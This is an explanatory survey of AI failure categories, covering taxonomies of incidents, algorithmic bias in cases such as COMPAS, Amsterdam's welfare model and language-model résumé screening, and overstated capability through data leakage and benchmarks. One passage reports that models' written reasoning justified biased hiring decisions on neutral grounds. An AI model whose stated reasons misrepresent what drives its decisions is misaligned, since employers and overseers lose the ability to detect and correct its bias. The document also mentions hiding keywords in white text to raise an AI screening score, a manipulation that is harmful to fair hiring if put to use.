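# Categories of harm from AI system failures: bias, overstated capability, software errors, accidents, misuse and liability

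## What counts as an AI failure, and how the categories relate

An AI system fails when it does not do what its developers intended, its sellers promised or its users expected. Some failures hurt nobody, but others cause people to lose their jobs, money, liberty or health, and the organisations responsible may then face lawsuits and bad publicity. People also harm one another with AI systems that work as designed. Companies, regulators and researchers sort these harms into algorithmic bias, overstated capability, software errors, accidents, misuse, legal liability and damage to reputation. A single event often falls into four or five of these categories.

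### The basic terms

A model is the part of an AI system that developers fit to data. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a job application, and computes an output, such as a name or a score. The AI system is the model together with the software, data, settings and procedures through which people use it. *Article 3* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines an AI system more abstractly as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The difference between model and system matters because many failures start outside the model, in a badly chosen setting or faulty ordinary code.

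Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring tool and runs it on its customers is both a provider and a deployer, while someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is neither.

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) considers three standards for deciding whether an AI system has failed and finds fault with each. Fitness for the intended use is inadequate because some intended uses are impossible. Meeting the vendor's claims is too weak a test if the vendor promised less than the problem requires. Meeting the expectations of everyone with a stake in the system is too broad, because it covers nearly every ethical complaint about AI. A workable answer is to keep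 all three standards and state in each case which one the system missed. The EU AI Act already combines the first two. It counts promotional and sales material among the sources that fix a system's intended purpose, and defines performance as the ability to achieve that purpose, so a brochure can help set the standard a product is judged by.

Harm means injury, loss or a violation of rights, whether a person, a group, an organisation or a whole society suffers it. An AI incident is, roughly, such a harm with an AI system somewhere in its causes. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has the most detailed general definition. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, describe an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at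 least one of these:

- injury to people or damage to their health, including their mental health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The words "development" and "use" make this definition broader than it looks. A company that trains a model on someone else's proprietary material may infringe copyright before any customer uses the product, and that infringement counts as an incident. So does deliberate abuse of a working system. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the example of a face recognition system built for security that someone uses to surveil people without their consent. The system works as intended but people are still harmed,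 so an incident can occur without any failure.

An AI system can also fail without causing an incident. The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" for an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, including near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. In 2014 Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that owners could switch off by waving at it, after finding in testing that the sensor could also switch the alarm off unintentionally. Raji and colleagues treat this as a missing safety feature. Under the OECD's definitions, such a flaw is a hazard until someone is harmed. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, counts near harms as incidents (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*), while laws that require companies to report incidents use narrower definitions.

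### One list, four kinds of thing

Business writing tends to present AI risks as a list. In *Confronting the risks of artificial intelligence*, an older example, McKinsey warned of discrimination, scripting errors, accidents, sabotage by disgruntled employees or outsiders, reputational damage and regulatory backlash. The lists have grown since. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a later McKinsey survey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) asked 1,719 people which AI risks their organisations were working to reduce. The options included inaccuracy, unfairness, unintended actions, AI-driven cyber-attack, physical safety, regulatory compliance and reputation.

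Seven categories recur under varying names: bias, overestimated capability, programming errors, cyber-attack and other misuse, accidents, legal liability and reputational damage. Bias, overestimated capability and programming errors are sources of failure. They are facts about a system, or about what people believe of it, and may exist for years before anyone is hurt. An accident is an event in which a system causes unintended harm during use or testing. Misuse also ends in a harmful event, but one that somebody intended. Legal liability and reputational damage are consequences that an organisation faces after the harm, whatever its source.

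Company filings show the problem with mixing the causes of AI failure with their consequences. *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025), from the business research group The Conference Board, found that 72 percent of the large US companies in the S&P 500 declared AI a material risk, up from 12 percent in 2023. (A later count, in PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), put the 2025 share at 83 percent.) Companies cited reputational risk most often, at 38 percent, followed by cybersecurity at 20 percent. But damage to reputation is a consequence, and companies listed several causes under it. 45 companies listed AI projects that might fail to deliver, and 42 listed errors and breakdowns in public-facing tools. According to Fortune (2025), the same heading included bias and hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents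 as fact. The percentages therefore do not establish that reputations are in more danger than computer networks, since the same biased decision would have counted as a legal risk if a company had expected a lawsuit instead of bad publicity.

Policy writing more often sorts failures by intent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of the scientific evidence for governments, has three headings, which Inside Privacy (2026) summarises as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (broad social harms such as disruption to the labour market). This scheme separates attacks from faults and omits the organisation's own losses. It is coarse for anyone who has to repair a system, since a skewed training set and a mistyped line of code would both count as malfunctions. Researchers who classify incidents instead separate cause from harm. The GMF taxonomy and MIT's causal taxonomy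 record why an event happened, while the CSET framework and MIT's domain taxonomy record what harm it did.

Sorting by source, event, intent and cost also has problems. Bias is the hardest category to place, because an unfair decision can itself violate rights and also lead to further loss. Misuse is difficult because some definitions include unintentional acts. The AI Act's "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers any use outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour might bring about, even without ill will, and the OECD also refers to unintentional misuse. For sorting harms by intent, it is more useful to count only deliberate acts as misuse and to treat a well-meaning person's wrong use of a tool as an accident. Costs also overlap with harms. Perset and Aranda place an organisation's financial and reputational losses under harm to property, so under the OECD's definition a company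 can be harmed by a system it sold.

### Four groups of failure

Raji and colleagues complained that critics and regulators argue over whether a system is fair or explainable before anyone has checked that it works. To find out how systems fail, they took a repository of more than 800 AI controversies, crowdsourced from people in journalism, and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed and harm had followed. They tagged each case with a cause, then merged and rearranged the tags over several rounds into four groups.

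The first kind of failure is attempting an impossible task, which better engineering cannot fix. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper on inferring criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". Critics answered that faces and criminal records could plausibly be linked only through biased ideas of who counts as a criminal. Other tasks are impossible because the necessary data is missing. Predicting where crime will happen requires an accurate record of where it has happened, but police records depend on which victims come forward and where officers patrol.

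Engineering failures arise while a team designs and builds a system. In 2011, Idaho set out to use a formula to calculate Medicaid assistance limits for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Some recipients reported sudden, drastic cuts, and officials told the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho that the formula was a trade secret. A class action forced the state to disclose it. The developers had discarded two-thirds of their historical records because of data entry errors and nonsensical entries, then built the formula on the rest. The officials who heard appeals felt they had no authority to question its results, so the case also involves missing safety features, which Raji and colleagues count as a type of engineering failure.

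Deployment failures appear only once a system is in use, when conditions change, an adversary attacks the model, or people apply it in ways its designers did not plan for. For example, the Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face recognition searches, which greatly raised the chance of a false match.

Communication failures concern what people say about a system. ScaleFactor, a start-up, told investors and small businesses that its AI could replace their accountants. According to former employees, dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand, and some customers received books full of errors.

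The common list and the four groups overlap only in part.

| Entry on the common list | Kind of thing | Place among Raji and colleagues' groups |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Source of failure | No group of its own; can arise in any of the first three |
| Overestimated capability | Source of failure | Communication failures; also impossible tasks, when someone sells them as possible |
| Programming errors | Source of failure | Engineering failures |
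| Cyber-attack and other misuse | Intended harm | Deployment failures, if the AI system is the target; otherwise none |
| Accidents | Unintended event | A possible result of all four |
| Legal liability, reputational damage | Cost to the organisation | None |

The scheme's biggest gap is the harmful use of a system that works, which Raji and colleagues left out on purpose. In 2022 they thought that fears of highly competent AI, whether misused or out of control, drew attention away from products that did not function at all. Capabilities have advanced a lot since then, so a taxonomy of dysfunction now covers a smaller share of what can go wrong. Their cases also predate companies' adoption of agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by acting on other software. By mid-2026, 40 percent of respondents from large companies told Tinkoff and colleagues that they were scaling up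 agents. The four groups can be stretched to cover agents' failures. For example, an agent's deletion of the wrong files counts as an unplanned interaction, a missing safeguard, or both. The scheme still works well for faults in systems that do not do their job.

### One invented case

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and a supermarket chain buys it to choose shift managers. The vendor advertises that the tool identifies good future managers with 95 percent accuracy. This is overstated capability, because the vendor tested the model on the same records it had learned from, which doesn't show how accurate it is on new applicants.

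The records are the chain's own hiring decisions over ten years, when store managers mostly picked men. The model is biased because it has learned to favour applications that resemble those of past hires, and it marks down part-time work and career breaks, which are more common among the women who apply. The script that loads applications into the system has a software error, which is separate from the model. Applicants leave the end date blank for a job they still hold, and the script reads the blank as zero months of service.

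Impressed by the 95 percent, the chain lets the system reject everyone who scores below 60, with no human check. Suppose the bias lowers some applicants' scores by 5 points and the loading error lowers the same scores by another 6. One woman, who deserves a 63, gets a 52. Either fault alone would have led to her rejection, so repairing only one would not have helped. Another woman, who deserves a 68, gets a 57. She would have passed with either fault alone but is rejected because of the two together. The question of whether bias or a bug caused these rejections has no single answer, and it leaves out the brochure, which is why the chain had no one checking them.

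Nobody at the vendor or the chain meant to turn away good candidates, so the rejections are also an accident, though most people use that word only for crashes and injuries. If the rejections break employment discrimination law, they are an AI incident under the OECD's definition. If a tester had caught the blank dates a week before launch, the same error would have been a hazard. The same fault also leads to liability when one of the women sues and others join her. It damages the vendor's reputation when a newspaper prints the brochure's promise beside a rejection letter and the vendor's other customers start to cancel.

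The story includes every category except misuse, and small changes would add it. If the vendor knew that the 95 percent figure was worthless, the overstatement would be deliberate deception, even though the software behaved exactly as before. An applicant could also attack the tool by hiding flattering keywords in white text to raise a score.

In the OECD's reporting framework, Perset and colleagues list several possible links between an AI system and an incident and invite whoever files the report to tick all that apply. Here that person would tick at least direct cause for the wrong scores, human error for the flawed training data, and overreliance for the missing human check. In Raji and colleagues' terms, the case combines communication and engineering failures. A harsher critic would also call the task impossible, since the chain has no record of how the people it turned down would have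 performed, and so no full record of who makes a good manager.

How a failure is labelled affects what people check. Raji and colleagues observe that audits of hiring tools concentrate on the four-fifths rule, under which each protected group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate, and rarely test whether the scores predict anything. Suppose the supermarket's tool selects 30 percent of men and 25 percent of women. The ratio is 0.83, so the tool passes the audit even though the loading error and the false accuracy claim remain.

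## Algorithmic bias: how unequal outcomes arise and how they are measured

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in a system's errors or decisions that unfairly disadvantages a group. Some differences are harmless. For example, a breast cancer screening programme invites many more women than men because women are at much higher risk. Finding a difference requires counting, though people disagree about what to count. Judging it unfair also requires a view of what the decision is for and who is harmed by mistakes.

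### Where bias enters

Bias can start with the data, because a model tends to perform worst on the kinds of people who rarely appear in its training examples. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80 percent or more of two benchmark photo collections, so a developer could score well on them without noticing the problem.

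Bias can also arise from the choice of what to predict. A model learns to predict a recorded quantity, the label, which often stands in for something that wasn't recorded. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* uses the term "label bias" for a stand-in that misrepresents some groups. In the classic case, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm used in US health care to pick out patients for extra help with complex conditions. They compared its risk scores with the medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at one academic hospital. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3 percent of scores, and 17.7 percent of those patients were Black. According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, removing the disparity would have raised that figure to 46.5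 percent.

The algorithm predicted health costs rather than illness. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, and the algorithm treated low spending as a sign of good health. It predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out, so a developer who checked its accuracy by race would have found nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one centre, and later developed a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that they warned against generalising to other sites.

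Deleting race or sex from a model's inputs does not remove the information, because other features can reveal it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added one line about membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. The line named either a historically Black college (Howard University or Morehouse College) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory), and this was enough to bias the models' decisions. Features can also reflect access to services. The checklist describes a stroke model whose predictors included colon cancer screening and sinusitis, which have little to do with strokes but identify people who see doctors often.

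Most systems turn a score into a decision with a cutoff, and the cutoff affects how unequal the results are. Suppose men's and women's test scores both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, but men average 60 and women 57. With a cutoff of 60, 50 percent of men and 38 percent of women pass, so women pass at 76 percent of the men's rate. With a cutoff of 80, 2.3 percent of men and 1.1 percent of women pass, and the ratio falls to 47 percent. The same 3-point difference in averages produces a larger relative gap in pass rates when the cutoff is higher.

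Past decisions also feed back into the data. Suppose a welfare office investigates 200 of every 1,000 migrants who apply and 100 of every 1,000 citizens, and in both groups one application in ten contains an error. The office finds 20 errors among the migrants and 10 among the citizens. A model that learns from errors found per 1,000 applicants will rate migrants as twice as risky. The office will then investigate more of them, and the next batch of data will seem to confirm the rating. Dividing errors by the number of investigations corrects this only if the office picks people at random within each group. If investigators follow their suspicions, their records do not give the true error rate for either group.

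Finally, staff decide what to do with the output. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates to interview for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI favored one group, participants also favored that group, up to 90 percent of the time. Some followed the advice even when they rated it as poor. The study deliberately used candidates who were about equally qualified, so following the advice did not mean passing over someone better. People might resist biased advice more if it did. Still, a company that relies on human reviewers to catch a tool's bias has reason to test whether they do.

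### Five measures and the four-fifths rule

The best-known argument over how to measure bias concerns COMPAS, a tool developed by the US company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores that Broward County, Florida, gave defendants in 2013 and 2014 with records of who was arrested again within two years. It counted scores of 5 and above as higher risk. Its published tables cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants and contain enough data to calculate all the usual measures of bias.

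| Measure | Meaning in this case | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate | Share of the group rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Of those not arrested again, the share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Of those arrested again, the share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
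| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Of those rated higher risk, the share arrested again | 63% | 59% |

The FPR and the PPV are easy to confuse because both depend on how many people the tool wrongly flagged. The FPR is the share of people who were flagged among those not later arrested, while the PPV is the share of people who were later arrested among those flagged.

The four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for employers, compares only selection rates. A group fails the test if its rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The rule concerns benefits such as jobs, so the nearest equivalent in COMPAS is a low-risk rating. COMPAS would fail because 41 percent of Black defendants received that rating, compared with 65 percent of White defendants, a ratio of 0.63.

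Because the rule uses a ratio, the same percentage-point gap is more likely to fail when few people succeed than when many do. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses as a benchmark a 2004 field experiment in which US employers called back about 9.7 percent of fictitious applicants with distinctively White names and 6.5 percent of those with distinctively Black names. The gap is 3.2 percentage points, but the ratio is 0.67, which is below the limit. An employer who accepted 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of another would pass with a ratio of 0.89, although the gap is 10 percentage points.

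### COMPAS and why the measures conflict

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who were not arrested again, the tool had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as White defendants. Among people who were arrested again, it had underrated the risk of White defendants more often. Northpointe "unequivocally" rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant. The company argued that a score is fair if it means the same thing for everyone, and that a higher-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for Black and White defendants (63 and 59 percent, respectively), a property statisticians call predictive parity.

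The two standards cannot both hold here, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved with short algebra. Take N people, a share p of whom will reoffend. The tool correctly flags p × N × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing by the (1 − p) × N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

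FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In one group the base rate p is 0.5, so 500 people will reoffend and the tool correctly flags 350 of them. Since those 350 are 60 percent of everyone flagged, it also wrongly flags about 233 of the 500 who will not reoffend, an FPR of about 47 percent. In the other group p is 0.3, so the tool correctly flags 210 of the 300 who will reoffend and wrongly flags 140 of the 700 who will not, an FPR of 20 percent. Someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in the group with the higher base rate, even though the tool's PPV and FNR are the same for both groups.

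Equalising the false positive rates creates another disparity. The tool would have to miss 70 percent of the first group's reoffenders, instead of 30 percent, to lower that group's FPR to 20 percent while keeping the PPV at 0.6. The alternative is to let the PPV differ, so that a flagged person's likelihood of reoffending depends on their group. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool produces no false positives.

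Critics also said ProPublica's cutoff was too low, but Chouldechova found that the gap in error rates persisted at a higher cutoff. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, the ratio between the groups' false positive rates grew from about two to about three. A more serious criticism is that a data processing error, identified in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019), inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error distorts the PPV, on which Northpointe's defence rests, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

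The two sides were answering different questions. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, which is the PPV, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being wrongly rated high risk, which is the FPR. Chouldechova also showed how unequal FPRs can lead to unequal punishment. Suppose a high rating meant 12 months in jail and a low one 6 months. With ProPublica's error rates, among defendants who would not be arrested again, Black defendants would serve about 1.3 months more on average than White defendants.

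The algebra shows that a gap in false positive rates would appear even in a tool with perfect data, so the gap alone does not identify a fault. COMPAS may still be biased, because the base rates come from arrests, not crimes. If police more readily arrest Black people for the same conduct, then arrest is a poor label for crime, as cost was for illness, and the equal PPVs are partly a product of unequal policing.

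### Language models in hiring

Much of the newest research on bias concerns large language models, the text-producing models behind chatbots. Many recruiters now use these models to screen applicants. Researchers usually test a model by giving it the same résumé under different names. The results conflict, even on which groups benefit.

Gao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They asked 14 models to decide, yes or no, whether to call back candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level vacancies, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in having a distinctively Black or White name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs and favored the White name in 953 of them, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in callback rates. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Ten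 of the 12 later models tested for gender favored women. Gao and colleagues suspect that companies overcorrected when they first tried to train bias out of their models and later reduced the overcorrection, since the newest OpenAI model in the group, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender, but they did not test that explanation.

Karvonen and Marks also found that models favored Black and female candidates under realistic conditions. The models showed little bias in a bare test with an instruction not to discriminate, but gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when the researchers added a real company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias and justified biased decisions on neutral grounds. An employer who tests a model on a simplified prompt, or reads its explanations,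 could therefore miss the problem.

Other studies found the older pattern. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, simulated résumé searches with three models and found the worst results for Black men. The University of Washington reports that the models favored names associated with White people 85 percent of the time and names associated with women 11 percent of the time. All three were embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers and rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. These models do not chat or follow instructions, so the training that may have changed the chatbots' preferences might not have affected them.

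Bias can also vary with what a model is asked to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. One of the five was a DeepSeek model. Gao and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model, perhaps a different version, favored women for callbacks by 2.12 points. A model could therefore favor women when selecting candidates for interviews but suggest lower salaries for them.

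The male résumés also used words such as "decisive" where the female ones used words such as "empathetic", so Keita and colleagues tested the effect of wording separately from that of name, title and pronouns. With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in some tests but made no detectable difference in others. Male-coded wording raised it in every test. The wording of job adverts can have similar effects. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), assertive wording in an advert lowered models' scores for women, and coded exclusionary wording lowered them for non-White candidates. Those effects depended mainly on labels that explicitly stated the candidate's group, which few real applications include.

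Average scores for one characteristic, such as gender, can hide bias against people with a particular combination of two. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher marks but Black men lower ones. Audits of the same model can also disagree. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two audits of one version of ChatGPT, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening while the other found neither. The evidence does not support a general claim that language models favor or disfavor any group in hiring. A finding about one vendor's tool is therefore weak evidence about another's, which matters for lawsuits such as the one against the screening company Workday. An employer has to test the model it uses, with its own prompts and adverts, and repeat the test when the provider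 updates the model.

### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

Error rates differ more between groups in face recognition than in hiring. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested how well 189 programs could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. Many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for White faces. Some programs developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and White faces, which suggests that the training data was partly responsible. Newer programs make fewer errors overall, so these ratios may not apply to the programs police use now.

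Even a very low false positive rate produces many false matches when police search a large database. If a program wrongly matches one pair of photographs in 100,000, and police compare a suspect's picture with a million others, they should expect about 10 false matches. If the rate is ten times higher for the suspect's ethnic group, they should expect about 100. At most one person in the list is the right one, so a match has a low positive predictive value (PPV). This is why police policies commonly treat a match as a lead to investigate.

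Officers do not always follow those policies. Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail in Kentucky after a 2024 arrest for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the lawsuit accuses a detective of violating department policy by relying on a face recognition match alone. In November 2026 a federal judge let the case continue and held that an uncorroborated match cannot justify an arrest. McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026) reports that police in Jacksonville, Florida, also treated possible matches as sufficient grounds for arrest.

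CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. This count includes only known cases, and it cannot be used to estimate anyone's risk of wrongful arrest without the number of searches for each ethnic group. The cases show how a program's error can lead to a wrongful arrest when an officer takes shortcuts in the investigation. A more accurate program would produce fewer false leads, and a proper investigation would rule out most of the remaining ones before an arrest.

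### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Smart Check, a model Amsterdam began developing in 2019 to decide which welfare applications to investigate, is unusually well documented because the city set out to avoid bias and then opened its work to journalists. A national algorithm had already helped produce false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents in the Netherlands, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that developers trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. They gave it 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and number of addresses, and left out gender, nationality, age and postal codes.

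The first version was still biased. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the model's false positive rates as 44 percent for applicants without Dutch citizenship and 26 percent for those with it. But its flags were wrong less often for non-Dutch applicants (33 percent) than for Dutch ones (40 percent). As with COMPAS, the model was unfair to one group by the first measure, here non-Dutch applicants, and to the other group by the second.

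The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Officials saw unjustified investigations as the main harm, since investigators could demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and reasoned that no group should bear a disproportionate share of them. The developers then reweighted the training data. Among applicants with non-Western nationalities, they gave less weight to those whose applications deserved investigation and more to those whose applications did not. They did the opposite for applicants with Western nationalities. In a test on past applications, the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost vanished, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

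In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than before without getting better at finding real problems. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

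The cutoff for investigation was probably too low for new applicants because it suited the training data, in which more than half of the cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the real population. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cutoff could have fixed the excess of investigations. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, the new applicants may have differed from the old ones, or the groups may have been too small for stable results. The city ran the journalists' tests itself, for privacy reasons, and could not fully reproduce its own earlier figures.

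Some critics had objected to the project regardless of its error rates. A council of benefit recipients and advocates argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an adviser to the city, warned that balancing the results by nationality would not protect smaller groups such as migrant women. The researcher Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* for addressing the causes of discrimination instead of adjusting a model afterwards.

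### Are algorithms less biased than people?

When Amsterdam abandoned its model, it returned to caseworkers whom the city's own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, reasonably asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. A review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, cited by Keita and colleagues, found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time. In the largest recent US experiment, with about 83,000 applications, the gap in favor of White names was 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation. Several of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' audit showed smaller gaps.

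Algorithms are also easier to test and correct than people. A researcher can show a model the same résumé twice with different names, but a recruiter would soon notice the repetition. Developers can change the label a model is trained to predict, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, or alter its internal workings. Karvonen and Marks measured how a model's internal activity differed between Black and White or male and female candidates, then shifted that activity to the midpoint while the model ran. The gaps between groups usually fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. Customers of most commercial models cannot make this adjustment because they have no access to the internals.

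On the other hand, a large employer's recruiters have different prejudices, which may partly cancel out, whereas a single model applies the same bias to every applicant. If many employers buy the same tool, someone it underrates will be underrated by all of them. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose fairly on their own and became biased only when the AI was, so replacing people with AI or having it advise them can increase bias. However, those participants knew they were in a study and may have chosen more fairly than they usually would.

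Comparing a model's error rates with zero, or with a human gap from some other experiment, cannot settle the argument. A fair test would randomly assign real cases to people working alone, the algorithm working alone, and people working with the algorithm. Each would have to select the same number of cases, because one that investigates more people will also wrongly investigate more. Assessors who did not know who had made the decision would then check the outcomes, including those of a random sample of people whom nobody selected, since otherwise the false negatives would stay invisible. Amsterdam came closer than most by measuring its caseworkers' bias before the pilot. But according to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced them completely during the pilot, which left no comparison under the same conditions. (The Pulitzer Center's account has a human reviewing each application alongside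 it.)

The test would also have to be large. Researchers would need about 3,800 people from each group to distinguish a 10 percent rate of wrongful investigation from a 12 percent rate, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap and the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Comparing the size of that gap between caseworkers and an algorithm would take about twice as many people in each arm of the test. A pilot of 1,600 applications could reveal a large bias, but it could not show whether a modest one was larger or smaller than the caseworkers'.

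## Overstated capability: how claims and trust outrun performance

Overstated capability is a claim or belief that an AI system performs better than it does in actual use. Some sellers lie about their products, but honest people also overestimate AI. Researchers misread their own tests, and users mistake well-written answers for correct ones. People also underestimate AI, often because they rely on old evidence.

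### Tasks the data cannot support

Some developers promise results their systems cannot deliver because the data lacks the necessary information. Raji and colleagues give the example of Watson, which IBM promoted as an aid to cancer care. US medical records are fragmented, often miscoded and organised around billing. When IBM worked with the MD Anderson Cancer Center on leukaemia records, the system struggled with time-dependent information, such as the order of treatments, which is often jumbled in doctors' notes. MD Anderson cancelled the project after spending $62 million. In another project, developers used invented patients instead of real ones, and Watson produced "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations.

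A task that is impossible with a team's current records and methods may become possible later. Current language models would probably read those notes better than Watson did, though no model can recover a treatment date that nobody wrote down. A buyer can start by asking whether a human expert with the same information could do the job. This test is not decisive, since models do find patterns in medical scans that specialists miss. But if no expert could do the job, the vendor should have to explain what the system's output is based on.

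### Test data that leaks into training

A developer normally trains a model on part of the data and measures its accuracy on the rest, the test set, which stands in for future cases. Leakage is any flaw that gives the model, during training or testing, information it would not have in real use. It raises the test score without improving the model.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest scans, several from each patient, and a developer picks 200 at random as the test set. Many of those patients will also have scans in the training set, so the model can recognise the person instead of the disease. Say the model is right on 98 percent of the 120 test scans from patients who are also in the training set, but on only 70 percent of the 80 scans from new patients. The developer will report an accuracy of about 87 percent, but the hospital should expect close to 70 percent because its future patients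 will mostly be new. Splitting the data by patient instead of by scan would have prevented the error.

Leakage has subtler forms. A developer may fill in missing values with averages from the whole dataset before splitting it, so the training data reflects the test cases. A model that forecasts events may learn from records made after those events. An input may also reveal the answer, such as a prescription for a drug that doctors give only once they suspect the disease.

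*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collected reviews that had looked for leakage in published research. One review found it in all 62 radiology papers examined, another in 53 of 100 neuropsychiatry papers, and a third in 11 of 58 software engineering papers. The reviewers did not sample their fields at random, so these are not overall error rates, but the problem is clearly common among trained scientists. Kapoor and Narayanan also reran published models that predict civil wars. When they corrected the leakage, the complex models lost their apparent wide advantage over older statistical methods.

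### Benchmarks and conditions of use

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to compare systems. Even without leakage, the score applies only to the conditions of the test. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese into English as accurately as people did. Raji and colleagues recount that outside researchers found the claim failed when judges saw whole documents instead of isolated sentences, or compared the output with the work of expert translators. The original test left out context, which is much of what makes translation hard, and used a low standard for human translation.

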